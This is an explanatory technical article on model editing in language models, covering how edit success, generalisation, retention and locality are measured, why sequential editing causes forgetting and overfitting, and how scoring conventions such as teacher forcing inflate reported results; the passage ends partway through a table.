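# Retention and edit success in model editing: how forgetting is measured and why continual-learning methods overfit edited data

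## What model editing changes and what it can damage

Model editing changes particular answers of a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Facts do not each have their own parameter, so a method for changing one answer (an editor) usually has to change numbers that many other answers also depend on. An edit may fail, or it may succeed while the model loses earlier edits or facts it previously had right. Testing only the edited answer will not reveal these losses.

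Take one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball. When the input is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the unedited model continues with "basketball". The edit asks for "baseball". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write an edit as

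$$e = (s, r, o \to o^*)$$

where $s$ is the subject (Michael Jordan), $r$ the relation (plays sport), $o$ the old answer (basketball) and $o^*$ the new one (baseball). Subject and relation stay fixed.

Meng and colleagues point out that an edit of this kind works in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. Similarly, changing Jordan's sport to baseball would not by itself make the model include him when listing baseball players.

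People edit models to correct errors and to update facts that have gone out of date. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) describes a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes one from 2019 that still gives Theresa May a higher probability than Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Retraining on corrected data would be the clean remedy, but few organisations can afford to retrain a large model. A lookup table in front of the model costs almost nothing, but according to *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), it fails when the question is reworded even slightly. Editing is much faster than retraining. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports that an edit took about two seconds on a single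 graphics processor for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Four families of editors

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the edited example until the model gives the target answer, sometimes with a limit on how far the parameters may move. Hypernetwork editors, such as KnowledgeEditor (De Cao and colleagues) and MEND (Mitchell and colleagues), train a second neural network to turn a requested edit into a change to the first network's parameters. Locate-then-edit methods find the layers that recall a fact and calculate a change to them directly. The standard examples are ROME, which writes one fact at a time, and its successor MEMIT, which writes thousands together. Added-memory methods leave the original parameters unchanged and store the edits separately. For example, the method in *Aging with GRACE* (2022) stores a key for each edited input, a replacement value, and a radius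 that determines how close a new input must be for the replacement to take effect.

Locate-then-edit methods treat certain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) inside the model as tables of keys and values, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes for MEMIT. A key encodes a subject, such as "Michael Jordan", and the MLP returns a value that encodes what the model associates with that subject. An edit changes the value returned for one key. But the same parameter matrix also produces the values for every other key, so MEMIT has to balance errors on the new associations against errors on the old ones. The user chooses how much weight the old ones get.

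### One edit, a batch and a stream

In a single edit, the experimenter changes one fact in a fresh copy of the model and scores the result. In a batch, the experimenter applies many requested edits in one joint change. In an edit stream, the requests arrive one after another, and each edit starts from the model produced by the previous edit.

The number of edits made in one batch grew quickly. Mitchell and colleagues applied up to 125 edits at once to a small question-answering model. Their score, averaged over the edited questions and rewordings of them, fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.67 for 125. MEMIT later inserted 10,000 false facts at once into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After the edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases. The edits in a batch must not contradict each other, so one batch cannot change Michael Jordan's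 sport to both baseball and soccer.

Streams of edits are closer to what happens once a model is in use. Huang and colleagues argue that mistakes turn up continually, and that any left uncorrected until the next scheduled update mislead every user who encounters them. In their formulation, the editor changes the model only when it gets an input wrong, and all past corrections must still hold after each edit.

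Making edits one after another is much harder. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to add the same 10,000 facts to GPT-J one by one, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in only 50.2% of cases. Scores for reworded prompts and related subjects were also about 50%, roughly what choosing between the two answers at random would give. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still found a gap between sequential and batch editing on a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, both broke down after about 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. The paper also derives a sequential update that matches the batch result at every step, at least in exact arithmetic, so the failures cannot be due only to the edits arriving one at a time. A good score on single edits predicts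 little about how a method will perform over a long sequence of them.

### Four groups of inputs

Suppose the Jordan edit is the 500th in a stream. The questions that matter afterwards fall into four groups.

- The edited input is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and edit success records whether the model now answers "baseball".
- Rewordings ask for the same fact in other words, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?", and generalisation records whether "baseball" appears there too.
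- Earlier edits are the 499 corrections already made, and edit retention records how many of them still hold.
- Everything else the model knew includes Kobe Bryant's sport, the capital of France and the ability to write a coherent sentence; locality records whether unrelated answers stayed as they were, and upstream retention records how well the model still performs on the kind of data it first learned from.

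The last group needs two scores because an answer can change without the model getting any worse on average. De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a question-answering model on one correction at a time. Every correction succeeded. Only 67.55% of the model's other answers stayed the same, but its accuracy on test questions fell by only 4.5%. This is possible because such models were weak to begin with. Huang and colleagues, who trained the same kind of model with the same settings, report 23.1% accuracy on test questions. A model that is mostly wrong can swap one wrong answer for another without becoming less accurate, though someone who had already checked those answers and built a product on them would still notice the change.

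Some questions don't fit neatly into these groups. If Jordan plays baseball, a question about the equipment Jordan uses should also get a new answer, though it is neither a rewording nor an unrelated question. Wang and colleagues measure such consequences with a separate score, called portability.

### Catastrophic forgetting and continual learning

Damage to earlier edits and to original knowledge is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network abruptly loses what it learned from one task when it learns another. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which cites work on the phenomenon going back to 1989, gives the usual explanation that training on the second task changes the weights the first task relied on. The second task's training objective does not penalize these changes.

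Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on a sequence of tasks without this loss. The 2016 paper proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier data. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the work under the same title, on two standard sequences of image tasks. They found that networks trained with EWC still forget significantly less than those trained without it, but learn new tasks slightly less efficiently.

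Huang and colleagues describe a stream of edits as a variant of continual learning, but the data differ. In continual learning, the network usually moves through different datasets or tasks, with many examples of each. An edit stream supplies one example at a time, all from the same task. A network can easily fit a single example without learning the intended change. For example, it may learn to produce "baseball" only after one exact string of words, or after any question about sport. Mitchell and colleagues observe that fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit in these ways, causing failures on both rewordings and unrelated inputs.

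The original training data is often unavailable. One defence against forgetting is to keep training on the old data alongside the new, but Mitchell and colleagues note that this requires permanent access to the full training set. MEMIT has no direct access to the keys and values that pre-training stored in a layer. It estimates a summary statistic of the keys from a sample of ordinary text, on the assumption that the stored keys resemble a random sample of the layer's inputs. Standard penalties against forgetting need less data, but in experiments by Huang and colleagues they did little to protect unrelated answers.

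Forgetting under a stream of edits can be gradual or sudden. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports using MEMIT to make up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one fact at a time. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously, as it had with ROME, although MEMIT forgot only about a third as many earlier edits. ROME's edit success stayed at 100% until the point of catastrophic forgetting, so tracking that metric alone would not have revealed the problem in advance.

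### zsRE and CounterFact

Experiments can test only a sample of a model's knowledge outside the edit, and the choice of sample largely determines which damage they detect. Most have used two datasets. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) names them as the prominent benchmarks for factual editing, and *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) still uses both.

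The first, zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), was originally built for extracting facts from text by asking questions about it. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) paid crowd workers to write question templates such as "Where did x graduate from?", kept 1,192 of them covering 120 relations, and filled in names from Wikipedia to get more than 30 million examples. De Cao and colleagues turned the collection into an editing test. They used one of the model's lower-ranked guesses as the new answer and produced rewordings by translating the question into another language and back. Mitchell and colleagues added another, randomly chosen question to each record to check locality.

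Both the target and the random question make the test easy. The target is one of the model's lower-ranked guesses, so the model already gave it some probability. An edit to Jordan's sport is most likely to change the model's answers about other athletes, but a question drawn at random from a huge pool will seldom be about anything so closely related.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to address both weaknesses, and introduced it in the same paper as ROME. Each of its 21,919 records has a false target answer to which the model assigns a low probability before the edit, so that success has to come from the edit. Each record also has two rewordings of the prompt and ten neighbourhood prompts, which repeat the question for other subjects that share the old answer. For an edit to the location of the Eiffel Tower, the neighbours might be the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées; for an edit to Jordan's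 sport, they would be other basketball players. Further prompts have the model write freely about the subject, to catch repetitive or inconsistent text.

The difference shows when one editor meets both tests. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-2 XL on each edit:

| Test of other answers | Unedited model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE, random unrelated question | 24.2% | 23.2% |
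| CounterFact, neighbouring subjects | 78.1% | 40.4% |

Scores are comparable only within each row because the scoring rules differ: zsRE requires the right answer to rank first, while CounterFact requires only that it rank above the new one. The editor looks almost harmless on zsRE, but on CounterFact it makes the model fail on nearly half of the neighbours it previously got right. The random question does detect a model's collapse. GPT-J's accuracy on it fell from 27.0% to 0.9% after 10,000 sequential ROME edits. However, it misses the spread of an edit to related subjects, such as "baseball" to Kobe Bryant.

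Scores on zsRE and CounterFact have several limitations. Researchers use different versions of a dataset for different families of editing methods. For example, *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* uses MEMIT's version of zsRE for locate-then-edit methods and MEND's version for hypernetworks. CounterFact's target answers are false, which makes it unrepresentative of real maintenance, where the new answer is usually true. Huang and colleagues instead edited only questions their model had answered incorrectly. Both datasets also consist of short factual statements and questions about them, so Liu and colleagues needed a separate test to check whether an edited Llama 3 had kept its general language ability. In that test, the model judges whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion.

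## Edit success and generalisation: when an edit counts as learned

For an edit stream, Huang and colleagues measure edit success and generalisation with two formulas. Let $f_t$ be the model just after the $t$-th edit, $x_t$ the edited input and $y_t$ the target answer. Their Success Rate over $T$ edits is

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}\big(f_t(x_t) = y_t\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For the Generalization Rate, each edit also has $N_t$ rewordings, $x_{t,1}$ to $x_{t,N_t}$:

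$$\mathrm{GR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \mathbb{I}\big(f_t(x_{t,i}) = y_t\big)$$

Suppose the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball" straight after the edit, and also outputs "baseball" for three of four rewordings. The edit then adds 1 to the sum in SR and 0.75 to the sum in GR.

The subscript on $f_t$ and the equals sign in these formulas matter more than they seem to. The subscript fixes when the test takes place, and the equals sign could mean that the whole answer is right, that most of its words are right, or only that the new answer has become more probable than the old one.

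### Right after the edit or at the end of the stream

Huang and colleagues test each edit on the model that the edit has just produced, before any later edit can disturb it. Other work uses a single edited model for every question. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines reliability, another name for edit success, as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big(f^*(q_i) = o_i^*\big)$$

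where $f^*$ is the edited model, $q_i$ one of $n$ questions about edited facts and $o_i^*$ its new answer. If $f^*$ is the model at the end of a stream, an edit counts only if it has survived all the edits after it.

A method can look perfect or poor depending on whether success is measured right after each edit or at the end of the stream. Huang and colleagues ran streams of about 140 corrections on a small question-answering model, using zsRE. When they fine-tuned all layers, immediate success was 100%, but the final model gave the target answer for only 43% of the edits. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, immediate success was also 100% and final success was 30%. They also ran one much longer stream, in which they fine-tuned with a penalty on changing the model's outputs for stored examples. After 2,821 edits, immediate success was again 100%, but final success was 14%. Their own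 editor, Transformer-Patcher, which adds a few new neurons for each mistake, avoided this drop in the shorter streams, scoring about 99% on both measures.

The immediate score is still useful because the final score alone doesn't show whether edits failed at the start or worked and then disappeared. MEND scored 0.41 right after each edit and 0.00 at the end. Its hypernetwork had learned to edit the initial model, and after the first few edits the model had changed so much that new edits stopped working.

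### How scoring inflates edit success

Even for a single edit, the score depends heavily on how the experimenter collects and marks the answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editors on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering collections, and edited each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly. Average edit success on QAEdit was 95.6% with the scoring common in editing research, but 38.9% with scoring closer to ordinary use. On zsRE the same change lowered the average from 95.6% to 43.8%, so the new dataset can't be the main reason for the drop.

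Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing. A language model normally writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that under teacher forcing, the experimenter appends the correct answer to the question and collects the model's predictions for every position in a single pass. A wrong first prediction therefore doesn't affect the second, because the input already contains the correct first token.

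Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?" and the target "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Treating each word as one token:

| Part of the target already in the input | Model's next word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Beyoncé | BC |
| BC | Jean | Jean |
| BC Jean | is | and |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad |

Three of the five words match, so the edit scores 0.6. But when the model in the example writes its own answer, it produces "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong. Someone who barely knew the name Toby Gad could also guess "Gad" after reading "BC Jean and Toby".

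Teacher forcing is standard in training, where it stops an early error from spoiling the rest of the example. In a test, it reveals the answer by giving the model the correct earlier tokens before each prediction. It also reveals the answer's length, because the model makes exactly as many predictions as the target has tokens, so the test misses anything the model would have added.

The usual scoring has two further weaknesses. It tests the model on the exact question used for the edit, with nothing before it, while a deployed model usually also receives instructions or other context. It also measures the share of matching tokens, so a wrong answer can get partial credit.

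To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions, changing one condition at a time. The table shows edit success in per cent for five editors: FT-M (a form of fine-tuning), ROME, MEMIT, and two added-memory methods, GRACE and WISE. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
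| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model writes its own answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For most editors, the largest fall comes in the last row, but the size of each effect depends on the other conditions. Without the task instruction, fine-tuning's success stayed at 100% when the model wrote its own answer, then fell to 20.2% when the answer could run on. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem, which is fair if that includes leaking the answer's length as well as its words, since leaking the words alone has a smaller effect.

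They attribute the collapse of GRACE and WISE mainly to false statements that follow a correct answer. This explanation fits WISE but not GRACE, which had already fallen to 3.6% when the experimenters were still truncating answers to the target's length. A more likely cause for GRACE is the radius it stores with each edit. An instruction before the question probably moves the input outside that radius, so the stored replacement never takes effect.

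Whether the last row measures learning is also debatable. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the target, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and then kept repeating it. Another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" where the target was "April 1st". The first model has arguably learned the fact but not when to stop, while the second model's answer contradicts itself. The second-to-last row is probably the better guide to whether an edit has been learned, but the last row is the better guide to whether the edited model should be released to users, since they would see all of that text.

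Short targets hide some of these problems. When the target is a single token, teacher forcing has no earlier part of the answer to reveal. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that 20,534 of 20,877 CounterFact targets were a single token for Llama 3. This may be why Yang and colleagues saw a smaller fall on CounterFact, from 96.5% to 55.7%, than on the other two datasets. Longer targets can also be harder to write into the model. Park and Jo applied MEMIT to Llama 3 and to LLaDA, a model that fills in blanks across the whole answer instead of writing from left to right. When targets went from one token to four, edit success fell from 98% to 89% on Llama 3 and from 92% to 27% on LLaDA. Most of LLaDA's loss came from preparing the edit with every position of the answer blank, because LLaDA also has to work from partly completed answers during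 generation. Including those in the preparation raised four-token success to 73%.

The effects of lenient scoring and a long stream of edits compound each other. After 1,000 QAEdit edits made one at a time, fine-tuning on Llama 3 scored 92.5% with the usual scoring and 22.9% with realistic scoring. No other editor exceeded 19.5% with realistic scoring on any of the three models. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch scored well initially but declined sharply as more were added, and later batches scored lower even when first tested.

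### Three meanings of overfitting

Researchers use "overfitting" for three different failures. After an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, a model may answer "baseball" only for the exact wording of the edit, answer it wherever similar words occur (even when asked where Jordan was born), or lose knowledge unrelated to Jordan or sport. The Generalization Rate detects only the first failure because it tests only rewordings of the edit, so a model that answered "baseball" to every question would get a perfect score.

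These failures need separate tests because they do not always occur together. Park and Jo fine-tuned LLaDA on 500 CounterFact edits, using the limit on parameter changes that worked best. Edit success was 99%, but the model gave the new answer for only 28% of rewordings. Its average on six general tests was 76.2, against 76.3 before the edits, so fine-tuning had overfitted the wording but left general ability intact. On the same edits, MEMIT had lower edit success (91%) but gave the new answer for 56% of rewordings.

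ROME can fail on rewordings too, depending on which layer it edits. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J at different depths in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. Edit success on CounterFact was 100% at layer 5 and still 94% at layer 20. But on a separate set of questions, accuracy on rewordings of the edited fact fell from 92.5% to 31.7% between the same two layers.

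Their explanation is that ROME takes the subject's key from the original wording. A reworded question produces a slightly different key, and the difference grows in deeper layers. The average cosine similarity between the two keys (1 means they point in the same direction) dropped from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, and generalisation declined in a closely matching pattern. This suggests that the difference in keys causes the loss of generalisation, but both similarity and generalisation could decline with depth without one causing the other.

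Reducing one kind of overfitting in an edit can make another worse. Writing the same fact into six layers at once raised accuracy on rewordings to 97.5%, but on CounterFact the model still preferred the right answer for only 17.0% of neighbouring subjects, compared with 76.3% when He and colleagues edited layer 5 alone.

The old answer can also persist despite a high success score. In 46% of the cases He and colleagues examined, it was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens after the edit. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal rather than overwriting the original fact. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about editors more broadly. It uses the term "surface compliance" for cases where the model imitates the target output while its underlying knowledge stays largely unchanged.

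### When the new answer spreads

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, studied cases where an edited model gives the new answer to prompts that call for a different one. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which focuses on producing the target after the edited prompt.

Their benchmark, EVOKE, contains 1,489 false edits, such as changing the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. Two of its six tasks test whether the model recalls the edit, in the original wording and in a paraphrase. In the other four, "Steve Jobs" is always wrong:

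- Multi-hop reasoning needs the edited fact as a step towards another answer: "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?"
- Prefix distraction puts the new fact before a different question: "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon?"
- Subject specificity keeps the subject and changes the relation: "When was Microsoft founded?"
- Relation specificity keeps the relation and changes the subject: "Who is the founder of Amazon?"

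For these four, the main measure is the Editing Overfit Score, the share of questions $q$ for which the model finds the correct answer $a$ more probable than the edit's target $o^*$:

$$\mathrm{EOS} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{I}\big(P(a \mid q) > P(o^* \mid q)\big)\Big]$$

A high Editing Overfit Score is good, despite the name. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL in per cent. The paraphrase column is the share of rewordings for which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and the other columns are Editing Overfit Scores. "LTI" marks the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose.

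| Editor | Paraphrase | Multi-hop | Prefix | Subject | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.8 | 93.4 | 54.6 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.9 | 75.9 | 23.4 | 51.3 | 40.8 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 45.6 | 87.7 | 40.1 | 77.1 | 70.1 |
| MEND | 57.5 | 83.8 | 17.9 | 36.0 | 44.7 |
| ROME | 96.3 | 46.1 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 77.2 |
| ROME with LTI | 92.1 | 65.9 | 28.2 | 30.8 | 78.0 |
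| MEMIT | 92.7 | 57.1 | 20.6 | 26.0 | 77.8 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 90.2 | 72.0 | 26.0 | 38.2 | 78.8 |

ROME has the best paraphrase score and some of the worst overfitting. It barely affects answers about other companies' founders, but on nearly four in five other questions about Microsoft, it makes "Steve Jobs" at least as probable as the right answer. This fits how ROME and MEMIT store a fact, under a key for the subject. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* notes that the edited example is consistent with both "Steve Jobs founded Microsoft" and "say Steve Jobs whenever Microsoft comes up". Fine-tuning ties the answer to the whole prompt, so the overfitting extends to both the subject and the relation.

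In the unedited row, GPT-2 XL already fails almost half of the prefix questions just because they mention another founder, so the editor did not cause that part of the failure. In the multi-hop results, when Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 5.20% to 17.96%, which shows that the edit did affect the questions that depend on it. But the average probability of the irrelevant target rose from 0.27% to 41.03%, making it more likely than the correct answer.

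Zhang and colleagues then tried common remedies for overfitting:

- Limiting how far the parameters could move reduced the spread, but loosening the limit enough for rewordings to work brought it back.
- Making many edits in one batch hardly helped, because each fact still had only its own few examples.
- Adding paraphrases of the edit to the training examples improved the paraphrase score and worsened the rest, presumably because the model saw even more ways of going from "Microsoft" to "Steve Jobs".
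- Adding other facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, improved all four overfitting tasks.

The paper's abstract calls common strategies ineffective, which is too sweeping given the last result. The model seems to need examples in which the subject appears with a different answer.

Their own remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses the fact that a model can often reason correctly from a statement in its prompt. They give the unedited model the new fact as context, followed by the question, and record how it processes them. They then train the edit so that the edited model, without that context, behaves in a similar way. The training loss has three parts:

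$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SRC}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODC}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{N}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SRC}}$ keeps the internal representation of the subject close to the one recorded with the context, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODC}}$ does the same for the probabilities of possible outputs, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{N}}$ trains the model to give the new answer. The constants $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set their weights. When Zhang and colleagues removed $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODC}}$, ROME with LTI performed about as it had without LTI. With all three terms, LTI raised every overfitting score for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and lowered paraphrase scores by a few points, but most overfitting scores remained far below those of the unedited model.

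Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) is simpler than LTI and may reduce overfitting more. ROME and MEMIT search for the new value with a rate of 0.5, which most later methods inherited. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* reports that this rate pushes the subject's representation far outside its normal range. MEMIT with a rate of 0.01 and no other remedy beat MEMIT with LTI on every measure in the comparison. At least part of the overfitting on EVOKE therefore came from the learning rate, which had gone unexamined.

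The problem persists on newer models with the old settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, the same 2026 paper found that MEMIT's edit success was 99% to 100%, and at least 95% on rewordings of the edits. Yet on 70% to 75% of other questions about the edited subject, the model ranked the edit's target above the correct answer.

But EVOKE's probability scores can also make an edited model look worse than it is in conversation. The multi-hop test checks which answer is more probable immediately after the question, while a chat model can first work out that the founder is now Steve Jobs and then recall where Jobs studied. In the 2026 paper, edited models received EVOKE's multi-hop questions as ordinary chat messages, and another model graded how well their replies used the edited fact. Qwen3.5 scored 6.4 out of 100 before ROME edits and 65.8 after them. After the edits, 56.7% of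 replies received full marks and 24.2% received zero. In about four-fifths of the correct replies, the model reasoned through the edited fact step by step.

Letting the model reason helped fine-tuning much less. On Llama 3.1, fine-tuning had 100% edit success and 98.7% on rewordings, which would usually count as a well-learned edit. In chat it scored 17.8, compared with 55.0 for ROME. The fine-tuned model also gave the new answer to 88% of other questions about the same subject and 92% of questions about the same relation.

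## Locality: whether unrelated answers stay the same

Researchers have two ways to check whether an edit has changed unrelated answers. Some compare the edited model's answers with its answers before editing, and others compare them with the true answers. Both scores are called locality or specificity, but they can differ widely for the same model.

### Agreement and accuracy

Let $u_1$ to $u_n$ be questions unrelated to the edit, $a_1$ to $a_n$ their true answers, $f_0$ the unedited model and $f^*$ the edited one. The two scores are

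$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big(f^*(u_j) = f_0(u_j)\big), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big(f^*(u_j) = a_j\big)$$

*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) and *ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both define locality as agreement. *ROSE* is about editing models that take images as well as text. Meng and colleagues used accuracy for the zsRE scores given earlier.

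Papers don't always make clear whether they report agreement or accuracy. *MuEdit* (2026) defines locality as the accuracy of "predictions that should remain unchanged", which means agreement if the reference answers come from the unedited model and accuracy if they come from the dataset. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a formula for accuracy on neighbouring facts, but their numbers look more like agreement. Qwen3 8B scored 88.9% after 100 edits, but when they scrambled the subject's name in 100 CounterFact prompts, the right answer lost more than one percentage point of probability in only 41 of them. If the model knew nearly 90% of such facts, drops of that size should have been far more common.

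Suppose the unedited model answers 60 of 100 unrelated questions correctly. Editing could then have any of these effects:

| Effect of editing | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No answer changes | 100% | 60% |
| 10 right answers become wrong | 90% | 50% |
| 10 wrong answers become right | 90% | 70% |
| 10 wrong answers become other wrong answers | 90% | 60% |
| 20 right answers become wrong and 20 wrong ones become right | 60% | 60% |

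Agreement with the pre-edit answers is the same whether an edit corrects answers or makes them wrong, and a model can have perfect agreement while repeating all 40 of its old mistakes. Accuracy is the same in the first and last rows, although 40 answers changed, because the edit corrected as many answers as it made wrong.

More generally, let $l$ be the share of answers that go from right to wrong, $g$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $w$ the share that go from one wrong answer to another. Then

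$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - l, \qquad \text{agreement} = 1 - (g + l + w)$$

Accuracy therefore cannot fall by more than the share of answers that changed, but it can fall by much less, as it did in De Cao and colleagues' experiment.

Agreement is the better measure of locality because an edit should leave unrelated answers unchanged. But it has to be read alongside edit success, because an editor that does nothing gets a perfect score. In tests by Eskandar and colleagues on Llama 3, an added-memory method called DEFER had 100% agreement after 1,000 zsRE edits, but its edit success was 31%. GRACE also had 100% agreement and retained all its edits, but the model gave the new answer to only 37% of reworded questions.

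### What counts as the same answer

Accuracy on locality questions can miss the damage an edit does, because the unedited model often fails those questions already. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* took 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions and used another model to judge whether Llama 3's own answers were consistent with the dataset's. Only about 33% were. Even among those, Llama 3 matched the dataset's exact wording just 0.5% of the time. Exact matching marks "MIT" wrong, for example, if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Under that rule, almost none of the questions could show a loss of accuracy after an edit.

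Giving credit for each matching token under teacher forcing raises the scores but doesn't make them more informative. Llama 3 scored 40.6% on questions where its own answer was consistent with the dataset's and 37.6% on those where it was not, so knowing the fact added only three points. Much of the rest of the score presumably came from tokens that are easy to guess from the ones before, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts". An edit could therefore erase the fact and barely change the score.

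CounterFact's scoring rule is also lenient because it compares the probabilities of only two answers. If the Jordan edit made the model call Kobe Bryant a tennis player, the model would still pass as long as "basketball" remained more probable than "baseball".

Agreement avoids the mismatch with the dataset, but it still treats every answer as either the same or different. The 2026 paper instead compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token $v$ at the end of the question $q$. Its baseline measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

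$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} P_{f_0}(v \mid q)\,\log \frac{P_{f_0}(v \mid q)}{P_{f^*}(v \mid q)}$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move apart. Suppose the unedited model is asked which sport Kobe Bryant played and gives "basketball" a probability of 0.9 and "baseball" 0.1, and the edit shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. The model still answers "basketball", so agreement and accuracy are unaffected, but the divergence is about 0.23. A few more such edits might change the answer.

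To support comparing the models directly, the paper reports that such measures track the strength of the protection built into locate-then-edit methods, while the usual locality scores track it only weakly. This is partly true by construction, because the protection penalizes departures from the unedited model, which the new measures also detect. Still, the usual scores hardly respond when an experimenter increases the protection, which is a serious fault. The divergence covers only the first token of the answer, so it could miss later changes.

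### Which earlier model to compare with

In an edit stream, "before editing" can mean before the first edit or before the latest one. Eskandar and colleagues and Song and colleagues both compare with the original model. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, write the comparison as

$$\mathbb{I}\big\{ f_{\theta_i}(y \mid x) = f_{\theta_{i-1}}(y \mid x) \big\}$$

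where $\theta_i$ are the parameters after edit $i$ and $\theta_{i-1}$ those one edit earlier. Their text, however, calls the reference "the pre-edit model", and in their experiments on streams they make a whole series of edits before scoring the final model. Taken literally, the formula would then measure only the damage from the last edit, which would be of little use in a paper about damage that builds up. They probably compared with the original model, though their description fits either reading.

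The choice matters because small changes accumulate. Suppose each of 100 edits leaves 99% of unrelated answers as they were. A comparison with the previous model gives 99% every time. If the changes are independent of each other and no answer ever changes back, the share that still matches the original is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If each of 100 edits changes 1% of the answers, the final model could match the original on none of them, when each edit changes different answers, or on 99%, when every edit changes the same ones. Comparing each model only with the previous one is therefore almost useless for measuring total drift.

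Eskandar and colleagues measured agreement with the original Llama 3 on zsRE after edit streams of different lengths, and their results can be used to check the independence assumption. In the table, the predicted figure is the one-edit score raised to the power of 100.

| Editor | After 1 edit | Predicted after 100 | Measured after 100 | Measured after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 95% | 1% | 42% | 11% |
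| ROME | 96% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
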